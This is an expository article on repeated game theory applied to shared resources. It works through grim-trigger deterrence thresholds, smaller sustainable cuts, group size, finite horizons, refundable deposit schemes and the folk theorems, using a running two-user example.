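# Retaliation in Repeated Games: When Punishment Sustains Restraint in the Use of a Shared Resource

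## Sharing a resource as a repeated game

In a repeated game, players face the same choice together round after round, and each can base its current choice on what the others did before. Economists use such games to study shared resources such as fishing grounds, pastures, aquifers and clean air. Each unit that one user takes lowers the value left for the others, so users acting independently take more than is good for the group. They would all gain if everyone cut back, but each would gain even more if only the others did. Even where no court can enforce an agreement, users may hold back because taking too much this year could lead the others to take more next year. The question is when that prospect is enough to keep self-interested users to a joint reduction.

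The tools come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its non-cooperative branch covers cases where the parties cannot make binding agreements, as Mäler explained in *Award ceremony speech* when he presented the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

### Two users and a single round

Suppose two users draw on one resource. Both choose at the same moment how many units to take, and every unit is worth 120 minus their total use. Each user's payoff is therefore:

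own use × (120 − total use)

When two fishing fleets share a bay, each extra boat makes it harder for all the boats already there to catch fish. In this example, the fish stock recovers fully before the next round, though real stocks often do not.

If the partner takes y units, a user who takes x earns x(120 − y − x). The user earns the most at x = (120 − y)/2, which is the *best reply* to y. The best reply to 40 is 40, so when both take 40, neither can gain by changing its own use. This is the baseline use, and it is the only pair of amounts with this property. Total use is then 80, each unit is worth 40, and each user earns 1,600.

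Both users could earn more if they each used less. Their combined payoff from a total use of X is X(120 − X), which peaks at X = 60. If they split this evenly, each takes 30 units, 25% less than the baseline, and earns 1,800. But if one user takes 30, the other's best reply is to take 45, which earns 2,025 and reduces the partner's payoff to 1,350.

| First user takes | Second user takes | First user earns | Second user earns |
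|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 45 | 30 | 2,025 | 1,350 |

Suppose the two users have agreed to take 30 each and will meet only once. If one keeps its word, the other does better by taking 45 than 30. A user who expects its partner to take 45 does best by taking 37.5. The best reply to 37.5 is 41.25, and the best reply to that is 39.375. Each reply is half as far from 40 as the one before. If both users anticipate each other's reasoning, they will each take 40, whatever they promised.

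This happens because a user who holds back loses while the others gain. Starting from 40 each, a user who drops to 39 loses 1, and the partner gains 40. In *Games and Resources*, Harstad and Liski (2013) prove that, for a broad class of shared resources, each user considers only its own share of the damage and so takes more than the joint optimum, and that this excess grows with the number of users. With five users in the example, each takes 20 when 12 would be best for all, so the cut needed to reach the joint optimum rises from 25% with two users to 40%. Their model also covers pollution, where clean air is the resource and emissions are the units taken.

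The same arithmetic describes two firms that sell an identical product at a price of 120 minus total output and have no costs. Auguste Cournot studied this problem in the 1830s, and the tutorial *Cournot's duopoly model* finds its solution where the two firms' best-reply curves cross. In this model, a cartel that holds back output to raise the price is equivalent to a group of users sparing a resource, which here is the customers' willingness to pay.

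### Helping, giving and taking

Much of the theory uses a simpler game with only two choices, the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *The role of decentralized punishment*, a text from the United Nations food agency (FAO), a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. The helping game is this version with c = 1 and b = 3. If both players help, each gains 2. If neither helps, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. Refusing to help leaves a player better off by 1 whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet only once both refuse, and each gets 0 instead of 2.

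If each user can take only 30 (restraint) or 40 (overuse), the resource game is a prisoner's dilemma. A user earns 2,000 for overusing alone, 1,800 for joint restraint, 1,600 for joint overuse, and 1,500 for restraint alone, which is the ranking that defines the dilemma. Espinola-Arredondo and Muñoz-Garcia (2023) use the same setup in their textbook treatment, *Repeated Interaction in the Commons*, where two firms each choose high or low appropriation.

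The simplification leaves out differences in the size of actions and in the temptation to overuse. In the helping game, a player can only help or refuse, and always gives up the same amount by helping. Users in the resource game can cut back or overuse by different amounts, and their gain from overuse depends on what their partner does. Going from 30 to 40 gains 200 against a restrained partner but only 100 against one who already takes 40. Matching the size of a response to the size of an offence therefore requires the resource game.

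Contributing to a public good, such as a sea wall or a shared well, looks like a different problem, since it asks people to give something up and not to hold back from taking. It is the same problem with the sign changed. Let g be the number of units by which a user cuts its use below 40, and h the partner's cut. Multiplying out the payoff gives:

1,600 + 40h − g² − gh

Each unit of the partner's cut adds 40 to a user's payoff before the interaction term gh, while the user's own cut only lowers that payoff. If g and h are seen as gifts, this is a contribution game in which overuse means giving too little.

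People behave nearly, but not exactly, the same when they give to a common pot as when they take from one. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) put 3,653 people into groups of four for a single round. In one version, each person held 10 tokens and could give any number of them to a common pot. In the other, the pot already held 40 tokens and each person could take up to 10. The two versions are equivalent in theory. Without a time limit, people gave an average of 6.58 tokens in the first version and left 6.12 of the 10 they could take in the second. The gap was wider at the selfish extreme. Among people deciding under time limits in the first of the two studies, 10.5% took everything they could, while only 2 to 3% gave nothing. The main results of contribution experiments should therefore carry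 over to resource use, with some allowance for weaker restraint when people take.

### The game over many rounds

Now suppose the same two users meet repeatedly. The single round they repeat is the *stage game*, and the *history* is the list of everything both have done so far. In the standard set-up, which Manea (2016) describes in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, every player sees the whole history.

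A *strategy* is a plan that specifies an action after every history that could arise, including histories the player never expects to see. Even short games allow many strategies. If two people play the helping game twice, a strategy must specify the first move and then the second move after each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. That makes five yes-or-no decisions and therefore 32 strategies, including "help first, then help again only if the other player helped" and "always refuse."

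To compare streams of payoffs, each user applies a *discount factor*, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 counts for 90 if it comes one round later and 81 if it comes two rounds later. Manea writes a player's payoff over the whole game as

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the payoff in the first round, u₁ in the second, and so on. The factor in front puts the total back on the scale of a single round: a user who earns 1,800 in every round has a payoff of 1,800, whatever δ may be.

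A low δ can mean impatience or doubt that there will be a next round. FAO uses the second meaning and assumes that the game continues after each round with a fixed probability. When both apply, δ is the product of the two factors. A user who discounts next year's income by 5% and sees a 10% chance that the arrangement will collapse first has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The second meaning also makes the theory's infinite horizon less unrealistic, because a game can be short without having a round that the players know to be the last. For example, a game that continues with probability one half lasts two rounds on average.

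A known last round undermines restraint. Suppose the resource users will meet exactly ten times. In round ten they have no future cooperation to protect, so both take 40 whatever happened earlier. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they have no reason to hold back then either, and they take 40 again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they take 40 from the start. Espinola-Arredondo and Muñoz-Garcia reach this result for their two firms, and find that the firms can sustain lower appropriation if the game repeats forever and they give enough weight to future profits.

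The backward argument is fragile because it requires each player to be certain that the other will follow it. FAO reports a result by David Kreps and colleagues in which a small suspicion that the partner is playing tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, is enough to keep both players of a long prisoner's dilemma cooperating until near the end.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

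A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the single-round game, each user takes 40 in equilibrium. If both users take 40 in every round of the repeated game, whatever happens, that is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither can profit from restraint that the other will ignore. Repetition makes other equilibria possible but does not guarantee that the users will find a better one.

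The definition also allows some equilibria that depend on a bluff. Suppose each user announces that it will take 30 as long as both do, but that if either ever takes more, it will take 60 in every round from then on. If both carried this out, total use would be 120 and every unit would be worth nothing. A user who believes the threat could gain 225 now by taking 45, but would then face a partner who takes 60 forever. The best reply to that is to take 30, which yields 900 a round, half of what the user would get under the agreement. Anyone who cares even moderately about the future therefore keeps to 30. Since no one has a reason to switch strategies, this is a Nash equilibrium, and the threat is never carried out.

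Suppose one user slips and takes 45. Under the plan, both users then take 60 and earn nothing forever. But either of them could earn 900 by dropping to 30 instead. A self-interested user would do so, and a partner who realizes this has no reason to fear the threat.

Selten's remedy was a stricter requirement for equilibrium, which the economics site Econlib dates to 1965. A set of strategies is *subgame-perfect* if it forms a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. Mäler described this as excluding empty threats and promises, those that a player would not want to keep when the time came. The threat to take 60 fails the test. A threat to go back to 40 each for ever, which economists call grim trigger, passes the part that the first threat failed, because once both users expect 40, taking 40 is the best each can do.

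Testing a strategy after every history is difficult because there are infinitely many histories and ways to depart from the strategy. The single-deviation principle, which Manea gives as the way to test for subgame perfection, reduces the number of departures to check. It is enough to check those in which one player departs from the strategy in a single round and follows it from then on. If no such departure makes that player better off after any history, the strategies are subgame-perfect.

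The one-deviation check also rules out gains from longer series of departures. Suppose a long series raised a player's payoff. Discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing, so as long as payoffs in a single round stay within fixed limits, a version of the series that stops after enough rounds must also raise the player's payoff. If the last departure in that shorter series raises the payoff by itself, the one-deviation check would have caught it. If it doesn't, the player can drop it and be no worse off, and the same reasoning applies to the departure before it. Working backward this way must eventually reach a single departure that raises the payoff by itself.

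The threat to take 60 after a breach fails this check. A user who takes 30 just once gains 900 in that round and changes nothing later, since both users go back to 60 regardless. The threat to return to 40 passes after a breach, because a user who departs from it once loses something in that round and also changes nothing later. It remains to check the histories in which everyone has kept the agreement. A user who then takes 45 gains 225 at once but earns 1,600 instead of 1,800 in each later round. Whether the immediate gain of 225 outweighs a loss of 200 in every later round depends on δ, and therefore on how patient the users are.

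### More use or a separate fine

In these examples, users retaliate by using more of the resource. They can also punish an offender without using more of it, for example by imposing a fine, confiscating a net or shaming the offender publicly. These two kinds of punishment work differently, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

Retaliating through extra use requires no separate means of punishment, and up to a point it does not reduce the retaliator's earnings. A user at 30 against a partner at 45 earns 1,350, and would earn 1,400 by going up to 40 even if the partner stayed at 45. The drawback is that it also harms users who did not overuse the resource. When five users restrain themselves to 12 units each, each earns 720. If one of them overuses and the others respond by returning to the baseline of 20, everyone's earnings drop to 400.

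A fine can fall on the offender alone, but it is not obvious who would impose it. Suppose a user can give up 50 to take 250 from a partner who has just overused the resource. The partner loses more than the 225 gained by overusing, but if the two will never meet again, the sanctioner gains nothing by punishing, so the threat is as empty as the threat to take 60. In a repeated game, other users can give the sanctioner a reason to punish by punishing those who don't. FAO cites Robert Axelrod, who called such second-order rules "metanorms" and ran a computer simulation in which they sustained cooperation, provided that the players started out vengeful enough.

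People often punish overuse even without a strategic reason to do so. The National Research Council's *Appropriating the Commons* (2002) compares experiments on a common resource with and without an option to sanction. Without the option, total use came close to the one-round equilibrium for players who care only about money. With it, cooperation improved strongly because many participants sanctioned those who took too much. A group that restrains itself when its members can fine each other may therefore be relying on a willingness to punish that the theory of self-interested retaliation does not assume, so its success is weak evidence that the threat of heavier use would have been enough.

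## How patient users must be for retaliation to deter

A user who takes more than the agreed 30 units gains 225 at once but loses 200 in every later round. Comparing the two gives the lowest discount factor at which self-interested users will keep to the agreement. This minimum depends on how much they try to cut their use, how many users there are and how quickly they can respond to one another. The result changes completely if they know when the game will end.

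### The deterrence condition

Under grim trigger, each user takes 30 in the first round and keeps taking 30 as long as both users have always done so. After any other history, it takes 40 forever, even if the only offence was its own. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, contrasts this strategy with a naive version in which each user responds only to the other's offences. There, a user who has just taken 45 is supposed to return to 30 in the next round while its partner takes 40. That would earn it 1,500, but taking 40 would earn it 1,600, so it would not follow the plan, and the naive version is therefore not subgame-perfect.

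A loss of 200 in every later round has a present value of 200(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals 200δ/(1 − δ). Grim trigger deters overuse if the immediate gain is no larger than this:

225 ≤ 200δ/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.5 the later losses are worth 200, which is too little. At δ = 0.6 they are worth 300, which is enough. The two sides balance at 9/17, or about 0.53, and this is the patience threshold δ*. To state it generally, let D be the payoff from the most profitable overuse, C the payoff from keeping the agreement and N the payoff in the one-round equilibrium. Then:

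δ* = (D − C)/(D − N) = (2,025 − 1,800)/(2,025 − 1,600) = 9/17

Users face the same future in every round, so a user who has no reason to overuse the resource in the first round has no reason to do so in any later round.

The economist James Friedman introduced this approach in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). "Supergame" is an old name for a repeated game. Most early work on subgame-perfect equilibrium in such games left out discounting, and Fudenberg and Maskin named Friedman as an early exception. The lecture slides *Infinitely Repeated Games* state the theorem: if an outcome gives every player more than the one-round equilibrium does, grim trigger sustains it whenever δ is close enough to 1.

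The theorem also covers unequal agreements, but these require more patience from the user with the smaller share. Suppose one user may take 28 units and the other 32, earning 1,680 and 1,920 respectively. The user with the larger share keeps to the agreement if its δ is at least 0.38. The other needs a δ of at least 0.76, because it gains 256 by overusing and would lose only 80 per round to retaliation. An even split makes the smaller payoff as large as possible, which minimizes the patience required of the user most likely to cheat.

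Retaliation need not last for ever to deter, but shorter retaliation requires more patience. If both users go back to 30 after a single round at 40, an offender loses at most 200 later, which is less than the 225 gained. Two rounds of retaliation are enough if δ is at least 0.67, and three if it is at least 0.58. Slantchev finds the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma with a grim-trigger threshold of 0.5, where one round never works, two rounds require a δ of at least 0.62, and the required δ falls towards 0.5 as the punishment gets longer. Punishments harsher than the one-round equilibrium can lower the required δ further.

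The figure of 9/17 also depends on value falling in a straight line from 120. Escrihuela-Villar (2026), in *On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution*, applied Friedman's condition to two firms that face curved demand. In one set of calculations, the threshold rose from 0.57 when customers responded weakly to price to 0.99 when they responded very strongly. Stronger responses made cheating more profitable, which outweighed the larger loss from a breakdown.

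### Smaller cuts for less patient users

Below the threshold, users can't sustain the best agreement, but they may sustain a more modest one. Suppose each cuts its use by d units below 40. Each then earns 1,600 + 40d − 2d². A user who cheats does best by taking 40 + d/2, which earns 2.25d² more than keeping the agreement. After that, both return to 40, and the cheat loses 40d − 2d² in every later round. The deterrence condition becomes:

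2.25d² ≤ (40d − 2d²) × δ/(1 − δ)

Solving for d shows that the largest sustainable cut is 160δ/(9 − δ) units, up to the 10 units that are best for both.

| Discount factor | Largest cut (units) | Share of baseline use | Each user earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.5% | 1,665 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 9.1% | 1,719 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 13.8% | 1,760 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 23.5% | 1,799 |
| 0.53 | 10 | 25% | 1,800 |

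Very impatient users can therefore get much of the gain from cooperation. At δ = 0.2, the next round counts for a fifth as much as this one, but the users can still get 119 of the possible 200 units. At δ = 0.5, they fail the test for full restraint, but each loses less than one unit of payoff as a result.

Even impatient users can sustain small cuts, because as the cut shrinks, the temptation to cheat falls faster than the benefit of cooperating. Halving the cut divides the temptation by four but only roughly halves the benefit. Each user's baseline amount is already its best choice, so taking slightly more or less barely changes its own payoff, while a small cut by its partner brings a noticeable gain. *Infinitely Repeated Games* gives the general result for two players who each choose an amount. If payoffs vary smoothly around the one-round equilibrium, and each player's choice affects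 the other there, then at any positive δ the threat of returning to that equilibrium can sustain an outcome better for both.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on cartels, uses the same method for any number of firms. When the firms are too impatient to hold output at the monopoly level, their best agreement under grim trigger is the lowest output that satisfies the deterrence condition, and this output falls as δ rises. Other work reports only the threshold for the joint optimum. Escrihuela-Villar, for instance, counts collusion as unsustainable whenever δ is below that level. Users below the threshold may still hold back a good deal, even though they cannot reach the optimum.

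In the helping game, by contrast, a player who refuses to help saves the cost c now and loses b − c in every later round, so grim trigger works if δ is at least c/b, which is 1/3 when helping costs 1 and brings the other player 3. Letting the players give half as much help doesn't lower this threshold, because it halves both the cost and the benefit. They can sustain full help if δ is at least 1/3, but no help of any size if it is lower. The prisoner's dilemma that allows each resource user only 30 or 40 units is also all-or-nothing. Its threshold of 200/400, or 0.5, is close to the true figure of 0.53, but the model leaves out the smaller cuts that users with a δ of 0.4 could sustain. Many agreements that look hopeless in a two-choice model may therefore work with smaller cuts, provided that users can detect small amounts of overuse.

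### More users

When n users share the resource, each takes 120/(n + 1) in the one-round equilibrium and 60/n at the joint optimum. If the others keep to the optimum, a cheat does best by taking 30(n + 1)/n. Putting the three payoffs into the formula for the threshold gives:

δ* = (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1)

| Users | Gain from overusing once | Loss in each later round | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
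| 2 | 225 | 200 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 506 | 324 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 729 | 241 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 882 | 35 | 0.96 |

In a large group, each user's share of the joint optimum is small, so a user has little to lose if the agreement collapses but can gain a lot by cheating while everyone else holds back. With 100 users, each one's allowance is 0.6 units and earns 36, but a user who takes about 30 units instead earns 918. MIT OpenCourseWare's chapter shows that the threshold rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows, so for any given δ, a large enough group cannot sustain the joint optimum with grim trigger. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, places the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion.

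Users who are too impatient to sustain the best cut can still sustain a smaller one, but larger groups secure less of the possible gain this way. At δ = 0.5, ten users can't sustain the 45% cut that would be best for them, but they can sustain a 22% cut, which secures three-quarters of the possible gain. A hundred users with the same δ can sustain a cut of less than 4%, which secures about 15% of the gain.

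Larger groups do not always need much more patience, however. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form of contribution game. Each of n players gives either one unit or nothing to a shared pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor λ, between 1 and n, and divided equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Grim trigger sustains full contributions if δ is at least (n − λ)/(λ(n − 1)). With λ = 2, this threshold is 0.33 for four players and 0.44 for ten, and it stays below 0.5 for any group size.

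The threshold can even fall as the group grows. Suppose each unit contributed benefits every member by 0.5, however many members there are, as a sea wall might protect each house behind it. The threshold is then 0.33 for four players and 0.11 for ten, because a player who stops contributing will lose the contributions of nine others instead of three. Large groups are fragile in the resource game because they divide a fixed gain among more people.

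### What the discount factor contains

δ partly reflects time preference. People may prefer income now, and money received now can earn a return. Luna, in *Repeated Games*, gives the standard conversion δ = 1/(1 + r), where r is the rate of return per round. An interest rate of 5% gives a δ of 0.95. The rate would have to reach 89% per round to bring δ down to 9/17, or 33% to bring it down to the threshold for ten users. If a round is a year, ordinary interest rates are well below the levels at which retaliation would stop deterring overuse.

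Restraint is more likely to fail because the relationship may end than because users are impatient. With a time-preference factor of 0.95, two users can sustain full restraint only if the relationship has at least a 56% chance of surviving each year. Ten users would need at least a 79% chance. A fisher who expects to sell the boat soon may therefore be a worse partner than one who wants money quickly.

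Finally, δ depends on the length of a round, which in practice is how long a cheat can gain before the others respond. Slow detection therefore has the same effect as a longer round. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, consider players who divide a year into K rounds. If δ is the discount factor for the whole year, the factor for each round is δ raised to the power 1/K. Two users with a yearly factor of 0.25 could not sustain full restraint if they set their use once a year. If they set it monthly, the factor per round would be 0.89, well above the threshold. If they can change their use only once every five years, they need a yearly factor of at least 0.88.

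δ may change over time. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the chance of continuing starts near 1 and falls towards one half without ever reaching it. In each round the players face a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If defecting against a cooperator yields 5, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.6. The chance of continuing eventually drops below that, which makes cooperation impossible from then on, and backward reasoning rules it out in every earlier round too. If defecting yields 4, the threshold is 0.5 and cooperation can survive. Neither version has a last round, so the absence of one is not enough to sustain cooperation.

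Restraint is much more robust in games with smooth payoffs. Benoît and Krishna describe a result by the economists Bernheim and Dasgupta, who found that some restraint can survive even when the chance of continuing falls to zero, as long as it falls slowly enough. A chance that halves every round meets their condition, but one that squares every round, going from 0.5 to 0.25 to about 0.06, does not. As the end becomes more likely, users can make smaller and smaller cuts in their use, which reduces the temptation to cheat.

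### A known last round

If the users know which round is the last, the backward argument leads them to take 40 from the start, even if they don't discount the future at all. The same reasoning rules out building a reputation for retaliating. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes Selten's chainstore paradox, in which a chain store faces rivals who may enter its 20 local markets one after another. Fighting early entrants to scare off later ones gains the store nothing, because everyone knows that it will not fight in the last market.

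Backward reasoning rules out restraint only when the last round has a single possible outcome. Suppose that in every round two fishing fleets also decide whether to help maintain a landing stage. If both help, each gains 300, and a fleet that helps alone wastes its effort. A single round now has two relevant equilibria. The fleets take 40 units each in both, but they maintain the landing stage in one and let it decay in the other. They can therefore agree that they will maintain it in the last round only if neither fleet has overused the resource before. A fleet that overuses the resource in the second-last round gains 225 and loses 300 a round later, so both will hold back if δ is at least 0.75. The same threat sustains restraint in all earlier rounds, so the fleets take 40 units each only in the last round.

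Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a theorem based on this idea for long games with a known end. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains the proof plainly. If every player has a better and a worse one-round equilibrium, the group can promise to finish with a run of good ones and threaten any offender with a run of bad ones. This final run has a fixed length, so it hardly affects average payoffs in a long game. Before the final run, the players can use the same punishments as in an endless game.

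Smith also found that the method works exactly when every player can be given something to lose, either at the outset or through a chain of threats. In Smith's three-player example, only one player has two equilibrium payoffs at the outset. The threat of the worse one can make that player choose actions that give a second player something to lose, and the two together can then put pressure on the third. Without discounting, the second player's equilibrium payoff can vary only in games of at least 5 rounds, and the third's only in games of at least 19. If no chain reaches some player, that player gets its one-round equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game. Two users of the resource are in this position when 40 units each is their only one-round equilibrium.

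Even a very small incentive at the end of a finite game can make restraint sustainable. Benoît and Krishna consider players who divide a sum of money after the last round and receive nothing unless they name the same division. They prove that any positive sum is enough if payoffs are smooth, the players are patient and the game is long.

The running example shows how quickly the effect builds up. Suppose each user will receive a prize of 1 unit of payoff at the end, unless either has overused. Without discounting, this prize deters cheating on a cut of 0.67 units in the last round. That cut makes the last round worth 26 more to each user, so in the round before it each has 27 to lose and can sustain a cut of 3.4 units. One round earlier, the stake is 141 and the sustainable cut is 7.9 units. In the round before that, the stake is 332, more than the 225 needed for the full cut of 10. A prize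 worth less than a thousandth of one round's income can therefore sustain full restraint in all but the last three rounds.

A slight reluctance to cheat would have the same effect as the prize. Benoît and Krishna restate a theorem by Chou and Geanakoplos for players who ignore gains below some fixed amount, however small. In a game with smooth payoffs, such players can sustain cooperation over a long horizon. The prediction that cooperation fails in games with a known end therefore depends on people pursuing even the tiniest gain and expecting everyone else to do so.

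### Refundable deposits

Users can create a suitable prize from their own money, using a scheme that Salizzoni and colleagues designed in August 2026. In each round, the players first choose their actions and see what everyone did. Each then decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary. After the last round, the intermediary returns the deposits to everyone except the first player to break the agreement. Failing to pay counts as a breach, and after any breach the players go back to the one-round equilibrium and stop paying.

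Three rounds are enough in the running example if δ = 0.9. Each user takes 30 in every round, deposits 67.5 after the first round and 157.5 after the second, and gets back 225 at the end. In the last round, overusing gains 225 but forfeits the 225 deposited, so a user has no reason to overuse. In the second round, a user who takes 45 and refuses to pay gets 3,465 in present value over the rest of the game, the same as one who keeps to the plan. In the first round, keeping to the plan is better by 90. The deposits earn no interest, so they cost each user 27 in present value, compared with 542 gained from restraint over the three rounds.

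Spreading the deposits over the rounds keeps their cost down. Earlier proposals, many of them for climate agreements, had each party post a single stake before the game began. A stake of 225 held throughout these three rounds would cost about 43 instead of 27. Spreading the payments also allows a long game to build a large stake from small sums. At δ = 0.9, a deposit of 5 per round costs at most 50 in present value however long the game lasts, even before counting the refund, but after 100 rounds it has accumulated to 500. Salizzoni and colleagues use this difference to prove their main theorem, which states that if grim trigger can sustain a pattern of play in the endless game with some margin, deposits can sustain it in any finite game that is long enough.

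The stake must at least equal the temptation in the last round, whatever the discount factor and the length of the game. Salizzoni and colleagues calculated the shortest workable game for prisoner's dilemmas that other researchers had studied, and two or three rounds sufficed for most of them. Deposits do not make up for a lack of patience, though, because a player decides whether to cheat in the first round before paying anything. The value of later cooperation therefore has to deter first-round cheating. If δ is below the grim-trigger threshold, adding rounds does not help.

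Deposits also allow milder retaliation. In the contribution game, grim trigger ends all contributions after one breach, which hurts everyone. Salizzoni and colleagues instead let k players continue contributing, with deposits to keep them doing so. With eight players and λ = 2, full cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 per round, and a player who stops contributing immediately gains another 0.75. If all contributions then end, everyone gets 0. If two players continue, the group's total payoff is 2 per round, but the offender gets 0.5 per round without contributing. If four continue, the offender gets 1, as much as before the breach, and only the lost deposit would deter it. For games of ten rounds with δ = 0.95, they found that the refund needed to deter cheating rises with k and falls as λ rises.

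Under the cheapest schemes, a small misjudgment of the payoffs could lead a user to break the agreement. In the three-round example, a user is exactly indifferent between keeping the agreement and breaking it in the last two rounds. A safety margin requires larger or earlier deposits, which cost more. The scheme also needs an intermediary that can observe everyone's use and will follow the refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the need for commitment from the users to the intermediary. This is still less demanding than a court with the power to collect fines, because the intermediary only has to keep money the users have already deposited.

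## What the folk theorems prove

Under grim trigger, an offender faces nothing worse than the one-round equilibrium. A harsher threat might let less patient users sustain restraint, or let users sustain agreements that grim trigger cannot. The folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, show loosely that players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst punishment the others could impose. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues explain in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that the name comes from game theorists having known the result long before anyone published it.

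### What the others can force on a user

The theorems use two definitions. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if the players can produce it by repeating the same actions or by switching among several. A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player when it responds as well as it can.

In the running example, the minmax payoff is 0. If the partner takes 120 units, any unit the user takes has negative value, so the user's best response is to take none. The partner can't push the user's payoff below 0, because the user can always take nothing. Together, the two can earn 3,600 by taking 60 units. They can divide those units as they like, or reduce their combined payoff by taking more, so any two positive payoffs that add up to 3,600 or less are feasible.

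Sometimes the other players can hold a player to the minmax payoff only by acting unpredictably. In Manea's example of matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they differ. That player wins 1 by anticipating which side the opponent will choose, but can average no more than 0 if the opponent tosses the coin.

No equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax payoff, since the player could choose its best reply in every round. The folk theorems concern the payoffs above that level.

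### The early versions

The oldest version of the folk theorem is about Nash equilibrium. If feasible payoffs give every player more than its minmax payoff, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game produces them when δ is close enough to 1. In the proof, everyone plays the actions that yield those payoffs, and if one player deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff forever. A patient enough player does not deviate, because it would lose more in later rounds than it would gain in one.

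In the running example, a user who breaks the agreement to take 30 each gains 225 in that round. If its partner then takes 120 in every later round, the user loses 1,800 a round, so a δ of 1/9, or about 0.11, is enough to deter it. The same threat can also sustain very lopsided agreements, such as one that allows one user 1 unit and the other 59, earning them 60 and 3,540. The first user could earn 930 by taking 30.5 units once, but it will keep to 1 unit if δ is at least 0.94.

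These threats are not credible, however, because a partner who takes 120 while the offender takes nothing earns nothing, and could earn 3,600 by taking 60. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), Aumann recalls that in 1976 he and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, proved that the same payoffs are possible in subgame-perfect equilibrium if players do not discount the future at all. The others punish an offender only until it has lost what it gained. Any player who fails to punish is punished in turn, and so is anyone who fails to punish that player. Aumann compares this to a driver who does not try to bribe a police officer for fear that the officer will report the bribe. The officer would refuse it for fear that the driver would report him, and the driver would report him because keeping quiet is also an offence.

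With discounting, this chain of threats can break. Suppose a user who overuses must take nothing for one round while its partner takes 120. The partner gives up 3,600 by doing so, so it must face a punishment of its own if it refuses. At δ = 0.9, that punishment must last at least 3 rounds. Whoever has to carry out those 3 rounds must face 6 for refusing, and the next two punishments must last 10 and 18 rounds. The chain ends there, because no later punishment, however long, can make a user carry out the 18 rounds. Complying would bring it about 2,700 in present value, while refusing would bring it 3,600 at once.

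Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, found the same problem in a game where punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim. Each new level of threat has to be more severe than the last. Without discounting, players can always make a punishment more severe by extending it, but with discounting, distant rounds hardly count, so extending it eventually adds little.

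Friedman's theorem avoids the problem, since nobody needs persuading to return to the one-round equilibrium, but it covers only agreements that give every player more than that equilibrium does. This restriction makes no difference in the helping game, because mutual refusal already holds both players to their minmax payoff of 0. In the resource game, both users must earn more than 1,600, and the payoff pairs that meet this condition fill only 1/81 of the area that all feasible pairs of positive payoffs cover on a graph.

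### Two patient players

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that for two players, discounting does not shrink the range of payoffs that equilibria can sustain. Any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than their minmax payoff can be sustained in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1.

Their solution has both players punish at the same time. After any breach, each holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreement. If either departs from the punishment, they restart it. A player who departs can earn at most its minmax payoff in that round, because the other is already limiting it to that. Departing also delays the return to the agreement. Complying is therefore better, provided the punishment and the return to the agreement are together worth more than the minmax payoff.

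In the running example, both users would take 120 after a breach. Total use of 240 makes each unit worth −120, as when boats cost more to run than their catch brings in, and each user loses 14,400. Accepting this loss for one round in order to earn 1,800 a round afterwards is worthwhile if δ is at least 8/9, or about 0.89. Grim trigger requires much less patience for the same agreement. Fudenberg and Maskin designed the punishment to work for every feasible agreement, including the one in which one user takes 1 unit and the other takes 59, rather than to work at the lowest possible δ.

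### Rewarding those who punish

With three or more players, it may be impossible to hold every player to the minmax payoff at once. The players must then punish one offender at a time, and those punishing need a reason to do it.

Suppose three users have agreed to take 20 units each, which earns each of them 1,200. If one overuses, the other two punish it by taking 60 each for one round while the offender takes nothing, so nobody earns anything in that round. Either punisher could earn 900 in that round by taking 30 units instead of 60. If a user who shirks becomes the next target, and everyone goes back to 20 after a completed punishment, the punishers will do their part only if δ is at least 0.75.

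The plan can be changed so that, after the punishment, the offender may take only 18 units a round from then on, while the two punishers take 21 each. A punisher who shirks becomes the target and is later limited to 18 units, earning 1,080 a round instead of 1,260. With this extra loss, punishers need a δ of only 0.59 to carry out the punishment. At that δ, no user gains by breaking the plan at any other stage either, so the plan is subgame-perfect.

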